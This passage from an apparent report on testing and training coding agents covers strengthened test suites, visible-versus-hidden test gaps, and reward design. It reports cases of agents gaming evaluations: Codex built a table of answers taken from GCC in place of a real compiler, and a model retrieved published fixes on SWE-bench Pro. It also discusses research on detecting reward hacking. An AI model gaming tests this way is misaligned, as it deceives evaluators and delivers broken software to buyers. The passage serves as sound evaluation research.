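A year later, UTBoost's lead author and a largely new team published a much more aggressive search. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the tests for each task in two stages, using GPT-5 for most of the work.

The first stage uses coverage. The model writes new tests from the issue and the human fix, then revises any that depend on details of that fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. A separate program finds which nearby lines of code affect the fix or depend on it. If the tests do not run some of those lines, the model writes more tests.

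The second stage also uses mutation, but with more realistic mistakes than a changed symbol. The model has to write an incorrect patch that still passes the existing tests. If it succeeds, it writes a test that the human fix passes and the incorrect patch fails. In one task, a file format uses "NO" for a missing value, in any mix of upper and lower case. The model's incorrect patch accepted "NO" and "no" but rejected "No", which no existing test covered.

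Some of these mutants, which are meant to be wrong patches, are actually correct. In one case, the model said it had planted a fault and described it, but its patch differed from the human fix only by a missing comment. Each mutant therefore gets three model judgments on whether it behaves differently from the human fix, and the majority decides. On a sample of 100 mutants, the automated judge agreed with human annotators 98% of the time.

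Yu and colleagues ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), including at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks. All 30 agents changed rank, and the top agent fell to fifth place as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

The changes in rank look more dramatic than they are because the original scores were so close. Only 8.4 percentage points had separated first place from thirtieth, while individual agents lost between 10.6 and 18.4 points. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.82, where 1 would mean no change, so better agents still tended to rank higher. But the original scores of two neighbouring agents gave almost no indication of which one was better.

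Most of the gain came from the second stage. The model's initial tests caught wrong patches on 190 tasks, and writing more tests to cover unexecuted lines raised this only to 198. Adding the second stage raised it to 251. This fits the delivery fee example, where the tests already ran every line and lacked only the right order.

The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and found faulty logic in 47 and incomplete fixes in 35. In a task for the web framework Django, a "Save as new" button should appear for anyone allowed to add records. One agent's patch showed it only to people who could also change them. None of the original tests covered a user who could add records but not change them.

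The older UTBoost tests rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, and since the patches did not change, the difference comes entirely from the added tests. A low number of known false passes may therefore mean only that nobody has searched very hard. Choosing a harder benchmark does not solve the problem. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where agents score much lower, the SWE-ABS tests caught wrong patches on 97.

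### Deciding which answer is right

These numbers are only as reliable as the expected answers in the new tests. Testers call whatever supplies the expected answer an oracle, and the difficulty of finding a reliable one is the oracle problem. Suppose a customer of the mug shop orders $52 worth of mugs with the ten percent discount, bringing the total to $46.80. One implementation charges for delivery and another does not. Comparing their outputs reveals the disagreement immediately, but only the owner can say whether the $50 limit applies before or after the discount.

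Disagreements of this kind are common. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* used generated tests to compare 877 passing patches with the human fixes, and 260 behaved differently. Running all the developers' tests had caught only 45 of those 260. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not judge the other 51 because the issues did not specify what should happen.

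Human judgments of patches are also fallible. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judgments for each. All five agreed on 118 of them. In another study, generated tests contradicted the labels on 16 of 257 patches that earlier researchers had marked correct. On closer inspection, ten of those labels were wrong and the other six cases were false alarms.

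Some faults can be found without an oracle of this sort. A crash is wrong whatever the owner intended, and so is a stock of minus one mug. Wu and colleagues report that Opad, a tool that looks only for crashes and memory errors, rejected 321 of 427 patches that researchers had labelled as incorrect despite passing their tests. Such checks take little effort to apply to a large project, but they will miss a wrong charge that causes no fault of this kind.

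The oracle problem leads to a serious objection to strengthened tests. If the expected answers come from one reference solution, the new tests may reject correct programs that differ from it. This happened in SWE-ABS, where Yu and colleagues checked the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 where the tests enforced peculiarities of the human fix. One test required a piece of output to be no longer than 42 characters because the human programmer had happened to choose that limit.

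The researchers corrected those tests before producing the main results. Leaving out the 53 tasks still gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2% of the total, so the overly strict tests do not explain the main finding. The researchers also describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, which is misleading. As Wu and colleagues note, 10.6% is the share of tasks with a faulty test, and the share of correct patches that the tests would reject could be higher or lower.

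Inherited tests have the same problem, so rejecting every added test would not avoid it. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks. One task came from a pull request that fixed three bugs, but the task description mentioned only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The share of faulty tasks is probably lower in the whole benchmark, since this sample included only tasks that o3 had trouble with.

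The best way to check whether the new tests are too strict is to run them on several correct solutions that work in different ways. SWE-ABS does this with its equivalent mutants and loosens any test that rejects one. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) collects both correct and incorrect patches for each task. A good suite should accept all the correct patches and reject all the incorrect ones.

Sorting every patch correctly is much harder than telling the old code from the human fix. Wu and colleagues report that, in the best main configuration, generated suites failed on the old code and passed on the fix in 59.29% of tasks, but also sorted every other patch correctly in only 9.21%. The original benchmarks' tests determine the patches' labels, so a wrong patch that passes those tests is labeled correct.

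For a project that takes weeks, each alternative solution is an entire program, and there may be only a handful. Earlier submissions by different agents can be used instead. If one of them fails a new test that no requirement supports, the grader should remove the test or ask the owner to decide, and should treat the result as uncertain until then.

### How much a clean pass proves

Suppose the grader has done all this and the software passes every test. Simple probability gives a limit on how often it might still fail, at least under ideal conditions. Let *p* be the share of real uses in which the software goes wrong. If the grader picks *n* uses at random and turns them into tests with correct expected answers, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get a limit with 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

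(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If 93 tests all pass, the failure rate is below about 3/93, or 3.2%, with 95% confidence. If more than 3.2% of orders went wrong, all 93 tests would pass less than one time in twenty.

That is a fairly weak guarantee for a shop. With 1,000 orders a day, up to 32 could go wrong. Lowering the limit to one order in 1,000 would take 3,000 tests.

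Real suites do not provide even this much, because programmers test the cases they think of, not a random sample of real use. If all 93 tests place one order at a time, they provide no evidence about two customers buying the last mug at the same moment, which is where the shops built for Chauhan and colleagues usually failed. A suite also provides no evidence about combinations of features that nobody thought to test. Random generation does not help if it draws from the wrong population, as with KernelBench's fixed shapes. A suite of unusually difficult cases might provide stronger evidence than the formula suggests, but there is no way to calculate how much stronger.

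A buyer who is replacing an existing shop can come closer to the ideal by replaying a random sample of its recorded orders on the new one. The old shop's results then become the expected results, so somebody has to check that they were right.

The formula also assumes that nobody used the tests to build the software. An agent that can see all 93 tests can keep editing until they pass. In the extreme case, the software stores 93 answers, like the `return 1800` function, and fails on everything else. Its failure rate could then be close to 100% despite a perfect score.

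Ordinary revision has a similar but milder effect. Wu and colleagues discuss an experiment on 449 tasks in which models repaired code with the help of AI-generated tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 initial patches passed the generated tests, but 50 of these (21.8%) failed the hidden ones. After the model revised its patches using the test results, 251 passed the generated tests and 64 of these (25.5%) failed the hidden ones. The feedback helped, raising the number of patches that passed both sets from 179 to 187, but it added 14 false passes along with those 8 correct patches. The pattern was the same for GPT-4o.

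Choosing among many attempts by their test results makes passing weaker evidence that a program is correct, even if no agent edits anything in response to the tests. Each attempt is another chance for a wrong program to pass by luck, and selection keeps the ones that do. Hidden tests remain a fair check only while their results aren't used to revise or select the work. A buyer who returns a failed delivery with a list of the failed tests will need new tests for the next version.

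## Whether the tests keep up as the project grows

Customers of the mug shop use its features together. Suppose a customer buys two mugs with the ten percent discount code, paying 18 dollars for each, then returns one, and the shop refunds the full 20 dollars. Discount codes and refunds would each pass their own tests, because the fault appears only when a customer uses both on the same order.

The number of such combinations grows much faster than the number of features. A program with *n* features has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 groups of three:

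| Features | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 82,160 |

Doubling the number of features in a project gives about four times as many pairs of features and eight times as many groups of three. If the number of tests only doubles, the suite will cover a smaller share of these combinations.

The table makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Many features never affect each other (the shop's newsletter has nothing to do with its stock), and a single test that uses ten features covers 45 pairs at once. But the table leaves out the order in which a customer does things and the amounts involved. Real projects do have faults that appear only in combination. When Carlini's agents were trying to compile Linux, they had to track down pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

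### Testing features alone and together

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much combinations of features matter by giving agents 30 programs to write. They range from a JSON parser, whose reference solution has about 1,500 lines, to the core of an operating system, with about 110,000. The agent receives a specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests that each check one feature. The hidden tests check the same features in combination. The specification states that people will use the features together, and the reference solution passes both sets of tests.

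The main measure is the gap between the two scores:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Zhao and colleagues made 2,046 runs with several agents, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code's average gap between the two scores was 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers organized its repeated attempts.

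Large programs had the worst gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. Zhao and colleagues report a worst-case gap of 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. In the 100-point case, a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones.

The trend is real, but length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so a buyer could not predict the gap in a particular delivery from its size. Only eight tasks are longer than 25,000 lines, and several of those are compilers or databases, whose parts are unusually interdependent. A long program made of independent parts might do much better.

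SpecBench also keeps the number of visible tests about the same as programs get larger. The short tasks have 53 on average and the long ones 54, although the long programs have nine times as much code. The benchmark therefore measures what happens when a project grows and its test suite stays the same size. This situation is realistic, but the results do not prove that a larger suite would fail in the same way.

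### A database that passed every visible test

One of the tasks is a database that understands SQL, the standard language for querying tables of data. An agent's program for this task passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for each SQL command, and each piece worked alone. Here is the sort of query on which such a program fails, asking which cities have more than ten employees:

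```sql
SELECT departments.city, COUNT(*)
FROM employees
JOIN departments ON employees.dept_id = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.city
HAVING COUNT(*) > 10;
```

The database has to do three things in order:

1. `JOIN` attaches the details of each employee's department to that employee's row. The row now includes a city, which was not in the employees table.
2. `GROUP BY` collects the rows that have the same city. The agent's code for this command could not find columns that came from a join, so the query failed here.
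3. `HAVING` should keep only the groups with more than ten rows, but it has no groups to work on.

The visible test for `GROUP BY` used it without a join, so the missing column never mattered. The program lacked a shared record of the columns available at each stage, the tables they came from and any totals calculated so far. Every command needs to read and update that record, so adding it later means rewriting the code for all of them, which is a much bigger job than fixing an ordinary bug.

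The percentages for this task are rough because it has only 15 visible tests and 11 hidden ones. Each hidden test is worth about nine percentage points, so 35% is about four passes. The diagnosis is more reliable than the score because Zhao and colleagues read the code to find out why the queries failed.

Codex failed more blatantly when it was supposed to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, an established compiler already on the machine, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the hidden ones.

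Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the run kept the table of answers over the compiler because it scored higher on the visible tests. Selecting attempts by their visible scores was enough to produce this result, without anyone training the model to cheat.

These programs also show how to read the gap:

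| Program | Visible | Hidden | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that does nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Codex's genuine compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| The SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Codex's table of answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |

A small gap means only that the visible score was a fair guide to the hidden one. The software may still be poor, so anyone comparing agents also needs to see the hidden score.

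More attempts did not reliably help either. Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap as agents revised their programs. It never disappeared, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. An agent that revises its work to pass tests of single features can keep adding special cases without building the code that connects those features.

### Showing the agent more of the tests

If agents fail to combine features because the visible tests never require it, adding visible tests that do should help. Zhao and colleagues tried this in two steps. They first added tests that combined several features, then more that were about as difficult as the hidden tests. They did not change the hidden tests.

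The results were mixed. The gap on the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9. (This was a separate experiment from the run with the 65-point gap.) The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely moved on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues think extra tests help an agent that could have combined the features but had no reason to. When the combinations are too difficult for the agent, its attempts to pass more tests can break code that worked before.

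That explanation is plausible, but the gap alone cannot confirm it. If a database passed 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones, the gap would be 35 points. Adding harder visible tests could lower the visible score to 69% and the gap to 9 points without improving the software. The hidden score has to rise to show that the remedy worked. The database result is also weak evidence because, with only 11 hidden tests, 26 points is about three tests. The compiler has 299 hidden tests, so its 25-point change is much harder to attribute to chance.

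Another approach is to add tests gradually as the project grows. *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang et al., 2026) divides large projects into more than 5,300 units of development. It releases the tests for a unit when the agent is ready to work on it, and keeps the tests for finished units as regression tests. Carlini set up similar automatic checks after his agents began to break old features whenever they added new ones. Both arrangements protect existing behaviour only if somebody has written a test for it.

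### A compiler that accepted invalid programs

Carlini's project, Claude's C compiler, shows that even a large suite can leave out a whole category of behaviour. Its agents worked with the GCC torture suite, more than 900 C programs that compiler makers use to find faults. Zhao and colleagues write that the compiler passes the full suite, while Carlini gives a pass rate of 99%. On SpecBench's compiler task, Claude's C compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones.

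Combining features was not the problem. The compiler passed over 97% of the combination tests that used valid programs. It failed 50 hidden tests in all, and nearly all the failures were among 61 tests of invalid programs, which a C compiler should reject. One of the tests contains the same mistake as this program:

```c
int order_total(int price, int postage) { return price + postage; }
int main() { return order_total(20, 5, 2); }
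```

One program passes three numbers to `order_total`, a function that takes two. GCC reports an error, but Claude's compiler accepts the program. It also accepts programs that declare the same variable twice or store text in a variable meant for a number. Programmers make such mistakes every day and rely on the compiler to catch them.

The torture suite checks only that valid programs produce the right output, so adding more valid programs would not have revealed this fault. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) had already found the same gap in February, by feeding the compiler examples from a book on the C standard. Its author, who has written industrial compilers, suggests that the model's training data included few programs that a compiler should reject, because published code almost always compiles. He also points out that a free collection of tests already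 covers the 80 relevant clauses of the standard. Carlini's agents could have used it if someone had realized that it was needed.

The 14.5-point gap is harder to interpret than the fault. Carlini's agents did not develop the compiler against SpecBench, so its "visible" tests were no more familiar to them than the hidden ones. But 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from the torture suite, which the agents had used throughout. The size of the gap also depends on how many invalid programs Zhao and colleagues chose to include. The gap would almost disappear without those 61 tests. Doubling their number would widen it to about 26 points, assuming all 50 failures came from that group.

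### What the gap measures

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. That fits the broad definition of the term, but the name suggests cheating, and deliberate exploits such as the table of answers were rare in the programs they examined. Failures to combine features and missed edge cases were much more common, and Zhao and colleagues write that the database was "not the agent deliberately reward hacking".

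An earlier study, included as an appendix, uses the term "reward hacking" even more loosely. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips, and the study counted 73.8% of the optimizations as reward hacking because they sped up the small program but not the training of a whole AI model. Some of these may have been honest improvements to a part that takes up little of the total training time.

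The distinction matters more to a trainer, who needs a different remedy for each problem, than to a buyer, whose database is broken either way. Detecting and penalizing cheating, which the next section covers, will not teach a model to design a database.

Even honest work usually scores lower on tests that the agent has not seen. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of how to detect reward hacking during code generation, classifies eight training runs as honest even though their pass rates were 8 to 25 points lower on all tests than on the visible ones. Hidden tests are better than code review for checking whether a program works, but code review is better for catching cheating because it can show how the program passed. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language model reading the code was highly effective at detecting cheating in clear cases, and that adding hidden tests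 improved detection only slightly.

SpecBench also changes two things at once. The hidden tests are new to the agent, and they combine features. A low hidden score could therefore come from features that do not fit together, or from ordinary faults in single features that the visible tests missed. Such faults add up quickly. If each feature works in 95% of new situations, independently of the others, then a test that uses four features will pass about 81% of the time:

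0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

If the program passes all the visible tests, the gap is then about 19 points, even without cheating or a flaw in the overall design. For the pass rate to fall to 35%, each feature would have to fail in about 23% of new situations, which is a high rate but a possible one when a 30,000-line database has 15 visible tests. A third set of hidden tests, each limited to a single feature, would separate the two causes. If a program did well on those but badly on tests that combine features, the problem would be in how its parts fit together.

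Some hidden tests may also demand things that the specification never mentions. Zhao and colleagues say theirs do not, but a passing reference solution cannot prove that for any benchmark. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal (2026) had two AI judges look for such tests in other benchmarks, and the judges flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-bench Pro. Of the 2,186 patches that had failed on flagged tasks, 61% passed when Aggarwal relaxed the tests. Those benchmarks take their tests from pull requests and SpecBench does not, so the rates probably do not carry over to it. The results still show why somebody other than the benchmark's makers should read the hidden tests before treating every failure as the agent's fault.

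*The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) uses a different method and provides some support for the central finding. It looks for structural faults, such as parts of a program that do not match each other. It found failures in 44.6% of tasks that cut across configuration, page routing and database structure, compared with 13% to 16% of simpler tasks. The standard checks, which included ordinary tests, missed 97% of the failures it detected. Like SpecBench, it finds that code from language models fails most often where parts meet, but it is not a replication because it does not measure a gap between visible and hidden tests.

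### Longer runs and newer models

SpecBench's runs were short for the size of the programs. A run typically took two to four hours, and the agent had at most ten minutes for each step, or twenty on compiler tasks. The Claude Code runs, which used Claude Opus 4.6, cost about $3 each on average. Carlini spent nearly $20,000 over two weeks building his compiler with the same model. When Zhao and colleagues ran agents on the compiler task with one of their search methods, the median gap was 55 points.

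This comparison suggests that the large gaps come at least partly from how the agents worked rather than from a limit on what the model could do. It does not show whether time or testing made the difference, because Carlini's agents had far more of both and could compare their results with GCC's.

*Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also describes agents that worked for days. They spent 123 hours on a C compiler and wrote 219,676 lines of Rust, using $44 worth of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model. An early version passed 61 of 100 randomly generated test programs. After repairs, the compiler passed 93, and the other seven timed out, as they did when compiled with Clang, an established compiler. A later revision still passed those 93.

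So even agents running on an inexpensive model can improve a compiler of more than 200,000 lines without breaking what already works. But the agents made their repairs using the same 100 programs that produced the final score, so the 93 passes are closer to a score on visible tests than on hidden ones. A fresh set of random programs would be a fairer test.

In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Those with higher scores passed more hidden tests, although all the models had nearly the same visible scores. None closed the gap completely. If the trend continues, models released since then should do better. In *TestSuiteBench*, from October 2026, agents passed 82% of the reference tests when they built whole applications from detailed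 specifications.

However, a very capable model can still take many shortcuts. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the published fix, instead of working it out, in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor blocked access to the fixes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own weaker model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, so these results do not show that stronger models take more shortcuts.

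### Generating combinations instead of writing them

Writing a test by hand for each of the 9,880 groups of three features is impractical, but a program can generate tests that mix features at random. Regehr (2026), whose research group builds such tools for compilers, applied two of them, Csmith and YARPGen, to Claude's C compiler. Both generate random C programs. YARPGen can also compute what each program should print, while Csmith needs a second compiler for comparison.

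In an earlier trial, other users had already found that the compiler silently produced wrong results for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. It had looked almost perfect on valid programs in SpecBench's hidden combination tests, so those tests were also too few or too simple to expose the faults.

Regehr then used YARPGen to repair the compiler:

1. YARPGen generates programs until the compiler gets one wrong.
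2. Another tool cuts that program down to a few lines that still trigger the fault.
3. Codex fixes the compiler and adds the short program as a regression test.
4. The process starts again with new random programs.

After 11 fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs found no more wrong results. A similar run with Csmith also found none, and it was a more independent check because Csmith had not been used in the repairs. By the rule of three, 200,000 passes in a row put the failure rate below about one in 67,000, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the kinds of program that Csmith generates, and it doesn't show whether the compiler rejects invalid programs.

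Regehr had thought the compiler might be so specialized for its original tests that nobody could repair it. Chris Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, also saw signs that the agents had designed for the tests, and doubted that the compiler would generalize well beyond them. The 11 small repairs suggest that the design was sounder than this, at least for the part of the language that the generators cover. The SQL database, by contrast, lacked the structure its commands needed to work together. A low hidden score can come from a few small faults or from a bad design, and a buyer needs to know which before deciding whether to ask for repairs.

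In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (2026), Regehr counts 34 serious faults that remained after the compiler had passed the torture suite. He argues that none would have survived if the agents had used the program generators Csmith and YARPGen from the start, because a generator stands in for a vast collection of tests. Agents can also memorize a fixed list of answers, as Codex did, but not when a generator keeps producing new programs.

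The mug shop has no second implementation to supply the expected answers, but a generator can still check rules that must hold for any series of orders:

```python
def test_refunds_never_exceed_payments():
    for _ in range(10_000):
        shop = new_shop()
        for action in random_actions():   # buy, use a code, return a mug
            action(shop)
        assert shop.total_refunded <= shop.total_charged
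```

This would eventually catch the faulty refund. If a customer who paid 36 dollars for two mugs returns one, the shop refunds 20 dollars and the rule still holds. If the customer returns both, the shop refunds 40 dollars, which is more than the customer paid, and the test fails. Whoever writes the test has to think of the rule but not of that combination, and code that refunded too little would still pass.

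## Turning test results into a training reward

Running a large suite on one attempt gives thousands of results, but a training algorithm needs a single number. The trainer can reward an attempt only if every test passes, reward it in proportion to the share of tests that pass, give credit for milestones, or have another model predict the result before the attempt ends. The choice matters far more for a project with thousands of tests than for a bug fix with fifty.

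### Requiring every test to pass

Take the Kubernetes port, with its 3,600 or so tests. An earlier calculation showed how often slightly unreliable tests would reject a correct port. Now suppose the tests are perfect but the agent makes occasional mistakes, so that its port passes each test with a probability of 0.999, independently of the others. The chance of passing all of them is

0.999³⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.027

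so 2.7% of attempts succeed. If the trainer makes eight attempts at the task, the chance that none succeeds is

(1 − 0.027)⁸ ≈ 0.80

About 80% of such groups therefore contain no success, so the model learns nothing from them, even though a typical attempt failed only three or four tests. Even in a group with one success, an attempt that failed a single test is penalized as much as one that never ran.

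The share of groups with no success falls slowly as the number of attempts per group increases, and would still be about 17% with 64 attempts. For half of all attempts to succeed, the agent would have to fail about one test in 5,200 instead of one in 1,000.

One fault usually breaks many tests, so real tests do not fail independently. If the 3,600 tests formed 36 blocks of 100 that always passed or failed together, and each block passed with a probability of 0.999, about 96% of attempts would succeed. However, three quarters of the groups would then contain only successes, and the model also learns nothing from those groups. The trainer has to run a real suite on many attempts to find out where it lies between these extremes.

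### Paying for each test that passes

The obvious fix is to reward the fraction of tests that pass. An attempt that passes 3,598 tests then scores slightly higher than one that passes 3,590, so nearly every group of attempts contains some difference in score to learn from. The drawback is that the agent can raise its reward by focusing on whichever tests are easiest to pass.

Suppose the mug shop's suite has 80 tests of its pages and forms and 20 of its checkout. One attempt has perfect pages but no working checkout, while another has rough pages and a checkout that nearly works. Here is what each would earn, with a milestone reward that gives the pages 30% of the weight and the checkout 70%:

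| Attempt | Page tests passed | Checkout tests passed | All must pass | Fraction passed | Weighted milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect pages, no checkout | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Rough pages, working checkout | 50 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

With the fractional reward, training would favour the shop that cannot sell anything. The weights reverse that ranking, but someone has to choose them, and bad choices would distort the result in some other way.

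Fractional credit has also been disappointing in practice. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three small models on short programming problems and changed only the reward. Fractional credit provided more varied rewards, and one model learned faster with it at first. By the end of training, the share of problems solved on the first try was 0.3 percentage points higher than with the all-or-nothing reward in one comparison and 0.1 to 2.2 points lower in the other three. When the models had 16 tries at each problem, the share solved was about two points lower with fractional credit in all four comparisons.

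To find out why, the researchers looked at 392 problems on which no attempt in the group was fully correct, where fractional credit should help most. A language model sorted the wrong attempts into near misses, which needed only a small repair, and dead ends, which used the wrong method or were far too slow. Of the 318 problems that had both kinds, 116 had a dead end that passed more tests than the best near miss.

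In one problem, the program had to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others. One attempt multiplied the whole grid together and then divided. It passed 84% of the tests but failed the rest because the numbers became too large to handle in time. Another attempt was closer to the right method but passed fewer tests because of a logical error. Fractional credit, which rewards the share of tests passed, therefore pushed the model towards a method that could not solve the problem and away from a more promising one. Across a whole group of attempts, these effects largely cancelled out and hardly changed the chance of a correct solution.

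Two refinements, giving harder tests more weight and switching from fractional credit to the all-or-nothing reward after the first third of training, did no better.

These results are strong evidence against fractional credit for problems that the model can sometimes solve completely, because an all-or-nothing reward then has successes to reinforce. They are much weaker evidence against it for a project with 3,600 tests, where the model may never pass every test and even a noisy signal could be better than none.

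A small experiment on machine-learning tasks suggests that rewarding milestones can work better than rewarding only top performance. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), one model beat the median on 36.4% of tasks after training with milestone rewards, but on only 18.2% when just the highest level of performance counted. Judging by the percentages, there were probably about 22 tasks, so the difference is eight tasks against four. On one measure, another model did slightly better without the milestones.

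### Credit for steps and subtasks

A trainer can also keep the all-or-nothing reward and add small rewards along the way. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this by running the tests while the agent is still working. It applies each of the agent's edits to a second copy of the project and runs the suite there, so the agent doesn't have to wait. When the task is to build a whole project, the reward for each step is 0.1 for every additional test that passes, minus 0.1 for every test that stops passing. Earlier steps receive a small share of later gains, because a good edit often depends on having read the right file first.

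Rewarding changes in test results should make it pointless to break something and then repair it. An agent loses 1.0 for breaking ten tests and gains 1.0 for repairing them, so it ends up where it started. However, Cui and colleagues also limit the reward for a single step to between -0.6 and 0.3. An agent that broke ten tests in one step would lose only 0.6, and could then gain the full 1.0 by repairing them a few at a time, for a net gain of 0.4. The trained agents took fewer turns than before training, so there is no sign that they learned to do this.

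On NL2Repo-Bench, where agents write whole libraries, training on the final result alone raised a model's score from 25.7 to 28.0, while training with step rewards raised it to 33.1. The two methods also differed in other ways, but in a more controlled comparison on bug fixes, removing only the step rewards lowered the score on SWE-bench Verified from 63.8% to 59.4%. Performance also fell when Cui and colleagues made the step rewards too large.

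Subtasks are a coarser way of giving partial credit. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, divide 46 long tasks from software engineering, scientific computing and seven other areas into parts that a program can check. Each subtask gets a score *r* between 0 and 1 and a weight *w*, and the reward for the task is the weighted average:

*R* = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … )

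The agent can see a few simple checks, but most of the reward comes from harder hidden ones that use data with missing values, renamed fields or noise. This limits how much reward it can get from the easy parts.

The benchmark tested 17 models once on each task, making 782 runs:

| Reward | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more, counted as a pass | 50 | 6.4% |
| From 0.05 up to 0.95 | 491 | 62.8% |
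| Below 0.05 | 241 | 30.8% |

The best model, Grok 4.5, passed 13 of the 46 tasks (28.3%) and had an average reward of 0.51. Ten of the 17 models never got a perfect score, so an all-or-nothing grade would rank them equal, whereas subtask scores distinguish them. For example, Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks even at the 0.95 threshold, but five of its runs scored between 0.75 and 0.95.

Nobody trained a model on these rewards, so the results show only that graded subtasks can measure progress that a pass rate doesn't show. They would also make a good training signal only if a higher score meant that the agent was closer to finishing, which was often untrue of the short programming problems. A subtask such as "the checkout works" is probably a better signal than a raw count of tests, because an agent cannot complete it by passing easy tests of other features.

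### What the tests and attempts cost

Step rewards multiply the number of test runs. One SWE-MILE training run made 9,600 attempts and ran the tests 38,330 extra times, or about four times per attempt. The suites were small, taking 7.3 seconds on average, and ran alongside the agent, so they delayed the end of each attempt by only about two seconds. If the suite took ten minutes, the extra runs would take one machine 266 days. Each run would also take longer than the attempt itself, in which the model spent about five and a half minutes generating text.

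On large projects, the agent's own work can cost more than the tests. An average run of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench took 89 minutes and cost $10.79 at the model companies' list prices. Desai and colleagues report that a single SWE-Marathon run can cost hundreds of dollars.

In the comparison of fractional and all-or-nothing rewards, each training run used 786,432 attempts (768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 attempts per problem). At $10.79 each, they would cost about $8.5 million. A company training its own model would not pay list prices, but it still could not afford to waste 80% of its groups.

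### Predicting the result early

One way to save money is to stop each attempt early and estimate how it would have ended. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, do this in four steps:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol compares old attempts at a task, some of which passed the tests and some of which failed.
2. It writes a weighted list of criteria for that task, such as whether the agent found the relevant code or checked for new faults after an edit.
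3. During training, each new attempt stops after 40 turns.
4. A judge model scores the unfinished attempts against the criteria, and these scores become the reward. No tests run at this stage.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It solved 44.5% of the held-out tasks before training, 49.7% after ordinary training with complete attempts and real tests, and 51.6% after training with early rewards. Training with early rewards also used 52.7% fewer tokens than ordinary training, partly because attempts were shorter and partly because fewer groups of attempts were wasted. Ordinary training discarded 34.3% of its groups because every attempt had the same result, while the judge found the attempts too similar to compare in only 9.9% of its groups.

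The 1.9-point advantage is small, and the published margins of error do not include the variation between training runs. The token count also leaves out the old attempts, which somebody had to complete and test before the criteria could be written.

Surprisingly, the judge predicted the test results poorly. When two attempts had different results, it preferred the successful one only 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Yao and colleagues suggest that the judge may reward good working habits that the final tests don't measure. That would explain why such a weak predictor trained the model so well, but the judge may also have been wrong in many of the cases where it disagreed with the tests.

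Ordinary attempts lasted about 60 turns, so the judge saw roughly two thirds of the work in the first 40. An agent on a weeks-long project may take thousands of turns, and the experiment doesn't show what a judge could tell from the first 40 of those. But Yao and colleagues give some reason for optimism, since they report that agents rarely abandon a wrong diagnosis of a problem once they have settled on it.

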